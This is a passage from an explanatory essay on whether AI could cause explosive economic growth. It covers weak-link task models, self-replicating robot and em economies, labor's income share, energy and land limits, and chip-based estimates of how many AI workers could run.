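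One objection, from Coey, is that the model spreads new ideas across every task, while real companies would aim their research at the weak links, where they could make the most money. That would speed up progress on those tasks, but the incentive isn't new. Care homes and building firms have wanted to save on wages for decades, and the historical data already include whatever progress this produced. The objection would change the forecast much only if AI made such research more successful than it used to be.

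He thinks it might, by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries and choose better experiments. The slower simulation is very sensitive to this. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the research loop with one number. Growth eventually levels off if the number is below one and explodes if it is above one. It is 0.95 in the slower simulation and 2.06 in the faster one. They assume that ideas get harder to find as people discover more of them, and represent this with a parameter of −2. If AI eased this to −1.5, the 0.95 would rise to 1.14 and even the slower simulation would end in an explosion, though it might still take many decades.

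Coey also objects that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, so gains have to pass through the whole economy before they pay for more research. A direct loop could make AI workers cheaper and more capable much sooner. But if they only got cheaper at tasks they could already do, their share of income would fall, so the loop would also have to help them take on new tasks.

His most relevant suggestion for a virtual economy is to add digital workers to the model as a third kind of input, alongside machines and people. Companies could invest to increase the number of digital workers much faster than the human population grows. Whether this removes the weak links depends on what the digital workers can do. If they can't lift a patient or rewire a house, adding more of them won't get either job done. They could still help the people who do those jobs, for example by telling an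 inexperienced electrician what to check next. Coey notes that the model leaves this out, because it treats machines and people as alternatives within each task. Such help would make weak-link work less scarce, although much of the benefit might go to the electricians and their customers.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones mainly about dates. He cites a later version of the faster simulation, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, but he expects at least 30 percent by then. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as sitting up with a confused dementia patient, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires, because robots will be able to do general physical work by then.

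His evidence is that AI systems have become general learners, so skills they pick up on one task carry over to others. He points to measurements by the research group METR showing that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and he expects the same pattern in physical work. He also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from these systems. This point about timing is a fair criticism of any forecast that relies on past rates of automation. However, METR's tasks are mostly software work, and progress there is weak evidence about when a robot can rewire a house.

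Experience with earlier technology suggests a longer wait. Jones notes in his slides that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a driverless race in 2005 showed they could work. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are optimistic about AI's abilities but think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable, and note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

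Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He has been on leave from Stanford since June 30, 2026, as a paid employee of Anthropic, according to an author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his journal article. Anthropic approached him after he had finished the article.

Both sides agree that growth could explode if machines did all the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), part of a project that Karnofsky started, argues that forecasts of slow growth therefore assume full automation won't happen, which is a prediction about technology more than economics. That is largely true of the long run, but while people are still doing the remaining tasks, σ determines how much AI workers earn.

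The Bayesian Investor blogger accepts that weak links will still limit growth after 2030, but expects most of them to be inputs like energy rather than human labor. Energy would then earn the high returns that scarce human workers earn in Jones and Tonetti's model, and the owners of AI workers would collect those returns only if they also owned the power plants.

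## The case that machines overtake once they can build more machines

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman argued that AI would learn to control robots well enough to do physical work, and that the robots would then build factories, chips, power plants and more robots. People would have no essential tasks left, so they would no longer limit growth.

Shulman's scenario goes beyond a purely virtual economy because its AI workers also need mines, factories and land, while Karnofsky's have no bodies and earn their money by working remotely. If Shulman is right, the AI economy could become much larger than the human one even if remote work alone could never earn as much as Karnofsky supposed.

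### From robot control to robot factories

Shulman thinks robots today mainly lack good enough control software. An industrial robot costs about $50,000 to $100,000, and he says that with skilled enough software it could replace several factory workers. Human-level AI would provide that software, and a huge number of AI engineers could also improve the robots.

Today, an extra factory is worth little if there is nobody to work in it. The human population grows by only about 1 percent a year, so companies that kept building would end up with more equipment than people could use. If robots can staff the factories, workers and equipment can grow together, and doubling everything should roughly double output. Shulman points out that output already scales this way with human populations. Japan has few natural resources per person, but it has many times Singapore's population and a much larger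 economy.

Like Jones and Tonetti, he thinks computers haven't sped up growth so far because they could do only a small part of the economy's work. He estimates that each doubling of computing has raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15 percent. As computers learn to do most jobs, he expects each doubling of computing to nearly double revenue, or even more than double it. He disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about how long people will keep the remaining tasks.

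### How long a copy would take

Once machines do all the work, growth depends on how long the machine economy takes to copy all its own parts. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Shulman cites biology as evidence that machines could double much faster. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, can double in 12 hours, and duckweed, a small floating plant, takes a couple of days. Fruit flies, which have bodies and tiny brains, can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks.

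These examples show that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but they are weaker evidence that industry could do the same. A fly grows from food that other organisms have already made, but for robots to copy themselves, industry would also have to copy the many factories that make their parts and the factories that make the machines used there.

Shulman also compares the cost of equipment with what it could earn. He puts the price of an H100 chip at about $30,000 and thinks it does roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. If it earned $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours. He acknowledges that chips would cost more if companies tried to expand production quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment, which it normally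 pays for over many years. But even at three times the price, a chip would earn back its cost in 900 hours, or less than six weeks of nonstop work.

This shows that people would want to make more chips, but not how soon they could. After six weeks, a chip's owner might have the money for another one but still have to wait for someone to build the factory to make it.

Shulman's shortest estimate is for energy. The best solar panels take less than a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and about eight months in a sunny desert. The price of panels has also fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1 today. If AI brought roughly another tenfold improvement, he thinks the energy supply could double in about a month. He says only that robots could pay for themselves in well under a year. His one-month figure describes energy production after much more technological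 progress, so it shouldn't be applied to the first robot factories.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is more useful for the early years, because it starts with today's equipment and assumes only that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. American manufacturers produced about $1 of value in 2022 for every $2 of physical capital they used. At that rate, factories that made only factory equipment would take about two years to produce as much equipment as they contained. Forethought thinks running the factories day and night under better management would cut this to about a year or less.

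A $100,000 humanoid robot that did $240,000 worth of manual work a year would pay for itself in five months. The robots would also need new factories, and after allowing for those, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of about a year. It describes this work as a rough research note. The number of robots in the world last doubled over six years.

Growth would probably speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in number, and the first three took a year each, the number of robots could double ten times in a little over five years. Forethought thinks it might eventually double in weeks or even days. Rat populations can double in about six weeks, and rats are much more capable than fruit flies.

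### Hanson's copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument more than 20 years earlier. His later versions rely on emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains. A company would scan a skilled person's brain, run the model on a fast computer, train it for a job and make as many copies as it wanted.

Hanson (2016) explains in *The Age of Em* that the economy would then grow faster mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make other equipment. Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives two further reasons. The cost of computing falls quickly, so the cost of making workers would too, and computers would improve faster as more people and machines used them.

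Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put numbers on this. He added machine workers to human workers in a standard growth model, with conservative assumptions about how much each input contributes. Once machines can do any job, his model gives

growth = (general technological progress + 0.27 × yearly fall in computer prices) ÷ 0.23.

The 0.27 is the combined weight of labor and computers in production. The 0.23 reflects diminishing returns, because doubling all inputs in his model less than doubles output. He assumed general progress of 1 percent a year and computer prices that halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 percent a year. These assumptions give growth of about 45 percent a year, so the world economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If customers still insist on people for some jobs, it doubles every 27 months.

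Almost all of this speed-up comes from falling computer prices. If the price of machine workers halved only every ten years, growth would be about 12 percent by the same formula. If the price never fell, growth would be 4.3 percent, the same as in Hanson's model without machine intelligence. This matters for robots because motors and metal joints probably won't get cheaper as fast as chips have. Hanson also assumed that companies can make new equipment instantly and that it never wears out.

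Hanson's faster estimates come partly from history. The farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15, 60 times as fast. The earlier change from hunting to farming sped up growth about 250-fold. If AI caused a similar jump, the economy would double every three weeks to three months, although IEEE Spectrum gives a range of a week to a month. In his 2016 book, Hanson chose a doubling time of a few weeks, based also on how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods.

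Two earlier jumps are not much evidence for the size of a third. Hanson also cited his projection, based on past trends, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. The projection had wide uncertainty, but output per worker grew only 1.7 percent in 2025.

The answer to Karnofsky's question depends heavily on the doubling time. If a machine economy starts at 1 percent of the size of today's human economy and keeps doubling at a fixed rate, it has to double between six and seven times to match today's human economy.

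| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to match today's human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman, for energy after more progress | 1 month | 7 months |
| Forethought, with today's equipment | 1 year | 7 years |
| Hanson's model | 18 months | 10 years |
| Hanson's model, with some human jobs | 27 months | 15 years |
| Latest doubling in the number of robots | 6 years | 40 years |

An em economy could be huge even if each em were poor. Hanson expects competition between copies to push wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that, on Hanson's assumptions, the em economy would still be thousands to perhaps billions of times larger than the human one within two years.

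### What machines and people would earn

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out how machines and people would divide the income. He assumes that compute keeps growing without limit and that AI with enough compute can do any kind of work, including physical work, where he counts the energy needed as part of compute. He doesn't model how the computers would be built, so his results depend on something like Shulman's machine economy to supply them.

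Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or transporting goods, has to keep expanding for the economy to keep growing, unless its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows, and its price still won't rise without limit. His possible examples of supplementary work include hospitality, literature and customer support, and he suspects that academic economics may be another.

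In the long run, AI does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

output = A × (compute + human compute),

where A is how much output one unit of compute produces, and human compute is how much it would take to replace everyone who works. Output is now linear in compute, which means that each extra unit adds as much as the last.

Suppose a town produces only delivered meals. Machines need one unit of compute to cook a meal and three to deliver it, so they need four units per meal when working alone. The town also has 100 people, who can each cook or deliver one meal. They all become drivers, because delivering a meal saves three units of compute and cooking it saves only one.

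Replacing all 100 drivers would take 300 units of compute. If the town has exactly that much, it can make 150 meals. Machines cook all of them and deliver 50, and people deliver the other 100. Each driver earns three-quarters of a meal, as much as the three units of compute that could do the same job. Wages therefore total 75 meals, and the owners of the machines get the other 75.

With ten times as much compute, the town makes 825 meals. The drivers still earn 75 meals, but the machines now bring in 750, so the drivers' share of income has fallen from a half to an eleventh.

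The same calculation for the whole world starts with labor income of about $70 trillion a year, assuming workers receive about 60 percent of world GDP. For simplicity, it keeps wages at that level and ignores income from land.

| Times compute could replace all human labor | Machine income | Human wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $7 trillion | $70 trillion | 91% |
| 1 | $70 trillion | $70 trillion | 50% |
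| 10 | $700 trillion | $70 trillion | 9% |
| 100 | $7,000 trillion | $70 trillion | 1% |

Machines would bring in as much as today's world GDP once they could do about 1.7 times the work of all human workers, though some of that income would be spent on replacing worn-out chips and robots.

In this economy, unlike one with weak links, adding AI workers reliably raises income. If too few deliveries are limiting the town's output, the owners can move compute from cooking to delivery, so extra compute always has useful work to do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks no longer limits growth, as it did when people still had to do some of the tasks.

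Supplementary work wouldn't do much to change this. People might go on running restaurants and writing novels, but Restrepo shows that they would earn less than the cost of replacing them with compute, because otherwise someone would replace them. Their pay would stay below that limit while total output kept growing, so labor's share of income would still fall to zero.

Some economists expect people to keep paying for a human touch. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) mentions childcare, sports and religious services as possible examples. Shulman thinks parents would instead prefer a robot nanny that was available day and night, had learned from looking after millions of children and could provide expert medical care in an emergency. Even if he is wrong, people would have to spend an ever-growing amount on human nannies to stop labor's share from falling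 to zero.

### Automating factories or automating research

Karnofsky's AI scientists and software engineers would mostly do research, while Shulman's robots would also produce things. Trammell and Korinek review economic models of automating research and of automating production, and find that automating production more reliably speeds up growth.

If machines can do all production, then in the simplest case

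output = A × machines + B × people,

where A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is what one person produces. Even if technology stopped improving, machines could keep building more machines, and output would grow exponentially. If technology also improved, growth would keep speeding up. The robots might double in number one year and triple the next.

Automating only research has a less certain effect. The supply of human workers would still limit output. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that doubling the number of researchers eventually raises the level of technology by about 26 percent, too little to keep the research loop going by itself. If the human population grew by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run growth in output per person from about 0.33 percent to 0.5 percent.

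Some kinds of research give much better returns. For computer chips, the same studies suggest that doubling the number of researchers multiplies efficiency about 32 times, and estimates for AI software also suggest more than a doubling. At those rates, each advance could speed up further research, and growth could explode. But Trammell and Korinek warn that researchers may also need data from real economic activity, which more AI scientists couldn't produce by themselves.

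They think automated research would probably matter most because it would bring full automation sooner. So AI scientists could lead to an economy much larger than ours, but only if they invented machines to do the work that people still do.

Machines that can build other machines also wouldn't guarantee a boom in everything else. If people still had to care for patients and cut hair, those tasks would remain weak links however many robots there were, and customers might have little reason to pay for more robots.

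### Land, energy and heat

In 2023, Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if growth needs inputs the machines can't produce, those inputs eventually limit it. Land is one such input, but he thinks natural resources leave room for a great deal of growth.

People use roughly 10^13 watts of power, and about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Shulman supposes that machines could use 5 to 10 percent of that sunlight, at least a thousand times what people use now. That would provide about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 AI workers per person if computers were as efficient as the brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots. By Restrepo's formula, 50,000 AI workers per person would leave people with about 0.002 percent of income.

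Shulman values the AI workers' labor at more than $50 billion a year per person at today's wages. For 8 billion people, that comes to over three million times world GDP, so nobody could pay those wages. The figure is a better guide to how much work the machines could do than to what that work would sell for.

A thousandfold increase is only about ten doublings, so if energy use doubled every month, the machines would reach the limit in less than a year. Shulman thinks waste heat would be the hardest limit to get around, since the machines would warm the planet if they released heat faster than Earth could radiate it into space. To grow past that limit, the economy would have to use energy more efficiently or move into space, where he says there is room to release heat and about two billion times as much solar energy as reaches Earth. Hanson expects ems to need much less energy than human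 brains running at the same speed.

Raw materials look less restrictive. Shulman expects miners to use poorer ores as the best ones run out, which takes more energy. Trammell and Korinek make a similar point about rare-earth metals, which exist in low concentrations throughout Earth's crust. They also note that less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources today, and that this share isn't noticeably rising.

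Even if natural resources receive only 5 percent of income, they could slow growth considerably. In one model that Trammell and Korinek review, machines do all the work and long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by natural resources' share of income. With progress of 1 percent a year and a 5 percent share, the economy grows by 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent before automation. It doubles in less than four years, which is extremely fast by historical standards but far slower than doubling every month. If the share were 20 percent, growth would be only 5 percent a year.

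Fast growth itself might raise the share. Studies usually find that companies can't easily replace energy and other resources in the short run, but adapt much better over many years. An economy that doubled every few months would give them little time to adapt.

Scarce resources would also hurt workers. Restrepo shows that if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because people could keep working with each other as they do now. But if people also have to compete with robots for land and energy, wages can fall, and in one case that Trammell and Korinek consider, they fall toward zero.

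### Building sites and governments

Local opposition and planning rules already slow the construction of homes, factories and power plants in many rich countries. Shulman doesn't expect this to stop a machine economy, because some governments would see how much they could gain by allowing it. His example is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi partly by offering businesses a favorable environment. If the United States refused the new factories, the UAE might accept them and multiply its income a hundredfold.

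A small country couldn't start a machine economy alone. It would need chips, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced ones. The United States and some of its allies already restrict exports of AI chips. A few governments could delay a rival for years, at least until it learned to make the equipment itself.

So far, there is little sign that machines are starting to reproduce themselves. Trammell and Korinek mention ongoing work by one of them that examined supply chains for robots and computer equipment with data up to 2025 and found little evidence of explosive growth. That doesn't rule out explosive growth later, because on Shulman's account growth would speed up only once AI could control robots well.

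In 2026, people still build the data centers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports that construction workers on these projects earn an average of about $81,800 a year, 32 percent more than those on other projects. Some electricians earn $260,000. Electrical work makes up an estimated 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building a data center. The United States will need about 300,000 more electricians over the next decade, plus replacements for the 200,000 likely to retire. For now, AI companies are paying more for scarce human work to get more machines, much as Jones and Tonetti's model would predict.

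AI could increase physical production before robots can do manual work. Forethought imagines manual workers wearing cameras and microphones while AI systems tell them what to do. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive, better management would triple output, and former office workers would double the manual workforce. This estimate is probably too high. Well-run companies are productive partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the gains from better workers and better management may count some improvements twice.

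## How many AI workers the world's computers can run

AI workers need chips to run on, whether they work through a screen or control robots. Their number can be estimated by dividing the available computing power by the amount each worker needs. Researchers know the available computing power fairly well because chipmakers report their sales. The amount each worker needs is much less certain because people disagree about how much an AI has to do to count as one person. The estimate for the same set of chips can be 100,000 workers or 80 million.

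### Seven million workers at OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many AI workers OpenAI could run using GPT-5, its main model at the time. The estimate is based on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI produced each day. The chips OpenAI had for serving its models were together about as fast as 480,000 Nvidia H100s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed that they achieved only 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed, or about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

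An estimate based on customer use is similar. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message. Companies that build GPT-5 into their own software might have used another 4 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to reach an estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

The next step was to estimate how many tokens a person gets through in a day's work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, OpenAI could run

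19 trillion ÷ 240,000 = about 80 million workers.

But GPT-5 may need many more words than a person for the same work. When METR compared AI models with human programmers on software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could run only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Other work needs fewer tokens. For example, GPT-5 can translate a document using far fewer tokens than a human translator would think while translating it.

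Combining these approaches, Epoch AI estimates a median of 7 million AI workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is 750 times the bottom, so the median is very rough. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies.

These count as workers only on tasks that AI can already do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees in 2025, because people's jobs include many tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do, however many tokens it used. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

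The 7 million workers also work only eight hours a day, while Karnofsky's 300 million copies run around the clock. OpenAI had enough computing power to run about 2.3 million copies continuously, less than 1 percent of Karnofsky's number. To match world GDP, each of the 7 million workers would have to add about $17 million of value a year.

### Why other methods give other numbers

An older method assumes that a human-level AI needs as much computing as a human brain, which may do the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.6 × 10^19 a day. OpenAI's chips could then run

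10^25 ÷ (8.6 × 10^19) = about 116,000 workers,

which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. These workers never sleep, so they would do as much as 350,000 people working eight-hour days. That is still only a twentieth of 7 million.

The two methods give different answers because GPT-5 can write as fast as people think while using much less computing power than the brain is thought to use. People think at about 8 tokens a second. To write at that speed, GPT-5 needs roughly 1 trillion to 5 trillion FLOP per second, at least 200 times less than the 10^15 assumed for the brain. The methods would give the same answer if GPT-5 needed hundreds of tokens to do what a person does with one, but on METR's tasks it needed about 3 to 33. For current models, these measurements are better evidence than the brain comparison, at least for software work.

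Karnofsky and several later forecasters started instead from the computers that would train the first human-level AI. Their results depend on how much more computing a bigger model needs to run. Suppose a company trains an AI with 1,000 times as much computing as a current model, in the same number of days. It would need 1,000 times as many computers (or much faster ones), but it might not be able to run 1,000 times as many workers, because each worker could also need more computing.

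| Computing needed for each token | AI workers, compared with the current model |
|---|---|
| Stays the same, because better software offsets the larger model | 1,000 times as many |
| Grows with the square root of training computing | 32 times as many |
| Grows as fast as training computing | No more than now |

The middle row comes from a rule of thumb that developers should increase the size of the model and the amount of training data at the same rate. Prices so far are closer to the top row. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which cost customers four to six times less than GPT-4 at launch. Forecasts from around 2024 put the first population of human-level AIs between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, depending on these choices.

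A count of copies also has to account for their speed. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many AI researchers the leading company would run in the scenario *AI 2027*. He expected the company to have about 15 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and to use 6 percent of them to run AI researchers. That would be enough for 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second, about 50 times as fast as a person thinks. Together they would write 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than OpenAI's models did in 2025. By Epoch AI's two conversions, the copies would do the work of between 3 million and 93 million people.

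Running an AI faster also reduces the total work the same chips can do. Dean calculated that 1,000 of the specialized chips he expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy in the second group is 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by more than 90 percent.

*Compute as People*, a blog post by caseymilkweed, estimated the number of AI workers from prices instead. In METR's study, $80 of AI use did about 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour. Amazon charged twice that to rent an H100 chip for an hour, so one chip could do the work of two experts. Nvidia's customers had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, enough for 8 million AI workers. The world has about a billion knowledge workers, so even if AI could do everything they do, the chips could have replaced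 only about 1 percent of them.

Epoch AI estimates that an H100-equivalent does the work of about five people at a time, which is fairly close to two. But Amazon's price was unusually high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid about $2 an hour in 2024. At that price, $6 would rent a chip for three hours, and the number of workers would fall from 8 million to 1.3 million. The true number is probably higher, because part of the $6 was the AI company's profit.

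### Checking Karnofsky's two inputs

Karnofsky assumed that a human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. His figure for running it has held up well. If 10^25 FLOP a day is enough for 7 million workers, each one needs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per second while working, half of what he assumed. Some of this agreement may be luck, since Epoch AI's interval runs from about 10^12 to nearly 10^15 FLOP per second.

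Karnofsky's training figure of 10^30 FLOP is much more computing than developers are known to have used for any model so far. The largest run that Epoch AI lists in an overview of its findings is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 10^30 FLOP would come in 2030.

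With these newer figures, Karnofsky's calculation becomes

5 × 10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^13) = 10^13 seconds of work,

or about 317,000 years, a thousandth of his result. His large starting population came from that high training cost. If 10^28 FLOP turned out to be enough, human-level AI would come sooner, but the computing used to train it could run only about 6 million copies for a year.

AI companies have many more computers than they use for their final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers. Most of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company whose AI workers earned more than their chips cost could also rent other companies' chips. The number of possible AI workers therefore depends more on the world's stock of chips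 than on any one training run.

### The world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Because data centers take time to install new chips, probably only about 16 million were running.

The five leading developers used a little over 6 million of them. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models or the software that selects which posts and advertisements people see.

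Growth has slowed slightly since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Even so, Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI had been using at the start of the year. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold over 2026, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Dean forecast 40 million, which now looks too low.

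Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI works out to about 15 eight-hour workers per H100-equivalent. The table applies that ratio to larger groups of chips.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | AI workers, on tasks GPT-5 could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips for serving customers, October 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million |
| The same, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 13 million |
| All chips used by the five leading developers, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 89 million |
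| All AI chips running, end of 2025 | 16 million | 230 million |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2026, if the stock grows 2.6-fold | 52 million | 760 million |

The figure in the last row is about a fifth of the number of people with jobs. To reach it, companies would have to install every chip and stop using any of them for training, research or advertising. Every figure in the table has the same 750-fold uncertainty as the original estimate.

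Another problem is that H100-equivalents measure only how fast chips do arithmetic. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results in memory, and it has to fetch them again for each token it writes. With a long document, the chips spend much of their time fetching these results. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how quickly the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40 percent of the total stock, could generate text with Kimi K2.6, an open model roughly as capable as GPT-5. The last column below converts those speeds into a number of workers, at 2.7 million tokens a day per worker, the rate implied by the 7 million estimate.

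| Text the model reads for each request | Tokens written per second | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion | 640 million |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding work) | 6 billion | 190 million |
| 128,000 tokens (a long coding session) | 500 million | 16 million |

The same chips can run 40 times as many workers on short questions as on long projects. Most professional jobs involve remembering a lot about a project, so the lower rows are probably closer to what a company would get if it tried to replace its staff.

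Newer chips can run more AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, for the same arithmetic capacity. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

People use only part of this capacity for work. Epoch AI cites an estimate that AI models worldwide were processing about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input. If one token in nine was output, the models produced 48 trillion tokens a day, as many as 18 million AI workers would. Many of those tokens went into search summaries and casual chats. But the total was growing about tenfold a year, faster than chip capacity, so the spare capacity may not last.

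### From 7 million to 3.6 billion

If OpenAI's 7 million workers tripled in number each year, they would match the world's 3.6 billion employed people in just under six years:

7 million × 3^5.7 = about 3.6 billion.

That would be in the middle of 2031. Tripling is a reasonable starting assumption, because the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centers tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. The company's computing power grew faster, by about 17-fold over the two years, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

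The 3.6 billion would still count as workers only on tasks that GPT-5 could do. More chips would let OpenAI run more copies, but wouldn't enable the copies to do new kinds of tasks.

One company probably couldn't keep tripling for that long, since it would run out of other companies' chips to rent. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies have a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple what they have each year while the world total triples. Within five years they would have about 80 percent of the world total. The world as a whole started from a higher base, though. If all the chips running at the end of 2025 could support 230 million workers, tripling that number each year would bring it to 3.6 billion in two and a half years.

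Gains in efficiency would shorten these times, and heavier computing for each task would lengthen them:

yearly growth in workers = growth in chips × gain in efficiency ÷ growth in computing needed per task.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

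Part of the 13-fold fall comes from better chips, which the growth in H100-equivalents already includes. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance each year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a nearly ninefold gain from better software and smaller models. Combined with a tripling of H100-equivalents, that gain would increase the number of workers 26-fold a year.

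| What happens each year | Growth in AI workers | Time from 7 million to 3.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity grows 2.6-fold | 2.6 times | 6.5 years |
| Computing capacity triples | 3 times | 5.7 years |
| Capacity to run agents grows 4.6-fold | 4.6 times | 4.1 years |
| Computing capacity triples and software efficiency grows almost ninefold | 26 times | 1.9 years |
| The same, but each task needs three times as much computing every year | 8.7 times | 2.9 years |

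The efficiency gain is the least certain part of this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that prices fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on how capable the model has to be. Another study it cites found that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on a harder one. Some of these price cuts may reflect lower profit margins rather than lower costs.

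Benchmark costs also show that last year's abilities quickly get cheaper, but companies often spend the savings on harder work. Agents now use tokens to plan, run other software, check their results and start again when something fails. In a test of AI research skills that caseymilkweed cites, agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote 500,000 in an eight-hour run. Epoch AI reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for Claude Opus 4.7 to write about 5 million tokens. Those engineers still direct the work, so an AI that replaced one of them might need more tokens.

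If a day's work took ten times as many tokens as Epoch AI assumed, reaching 3.6 billion workers would take 2.1 years longer with annual tripling. If it took a hundred times as many, it would take 4.2 years longer. Failed attempts also use computing, so an AI that succeeds half the time needs about twice as much for each finished task, even if somebody can immediately tell which attempts worked.

### Chips and electricity

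Running 3.6 billion AI workers at GPT-5's efficiency would take about 250 million H100-equivalents, nearly five times the projected stock at the end of 2026. That is more than 160 times the capacity of the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build.

Dean expected the stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Better designs would provide 1.35-fold growth, and factories would make 1.65 times as many chips each year. He thought production would be limited by the packaging that joins processors to fast memory and by the manufacture of that memory. Chipmakers could expand processor output more easily at first, because AI used only a small part of the most advanced production lines.

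That spare capacity won't last. Dean expected AI to need up to 40 percent of those lines by 2027, after which chip production would grow only about 1.25-fold a year. Including improvements in chip design, total computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of tripling. Even so, if the world has 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and the stock grows at Dean's rates, the total will pass 250 million in 2029.

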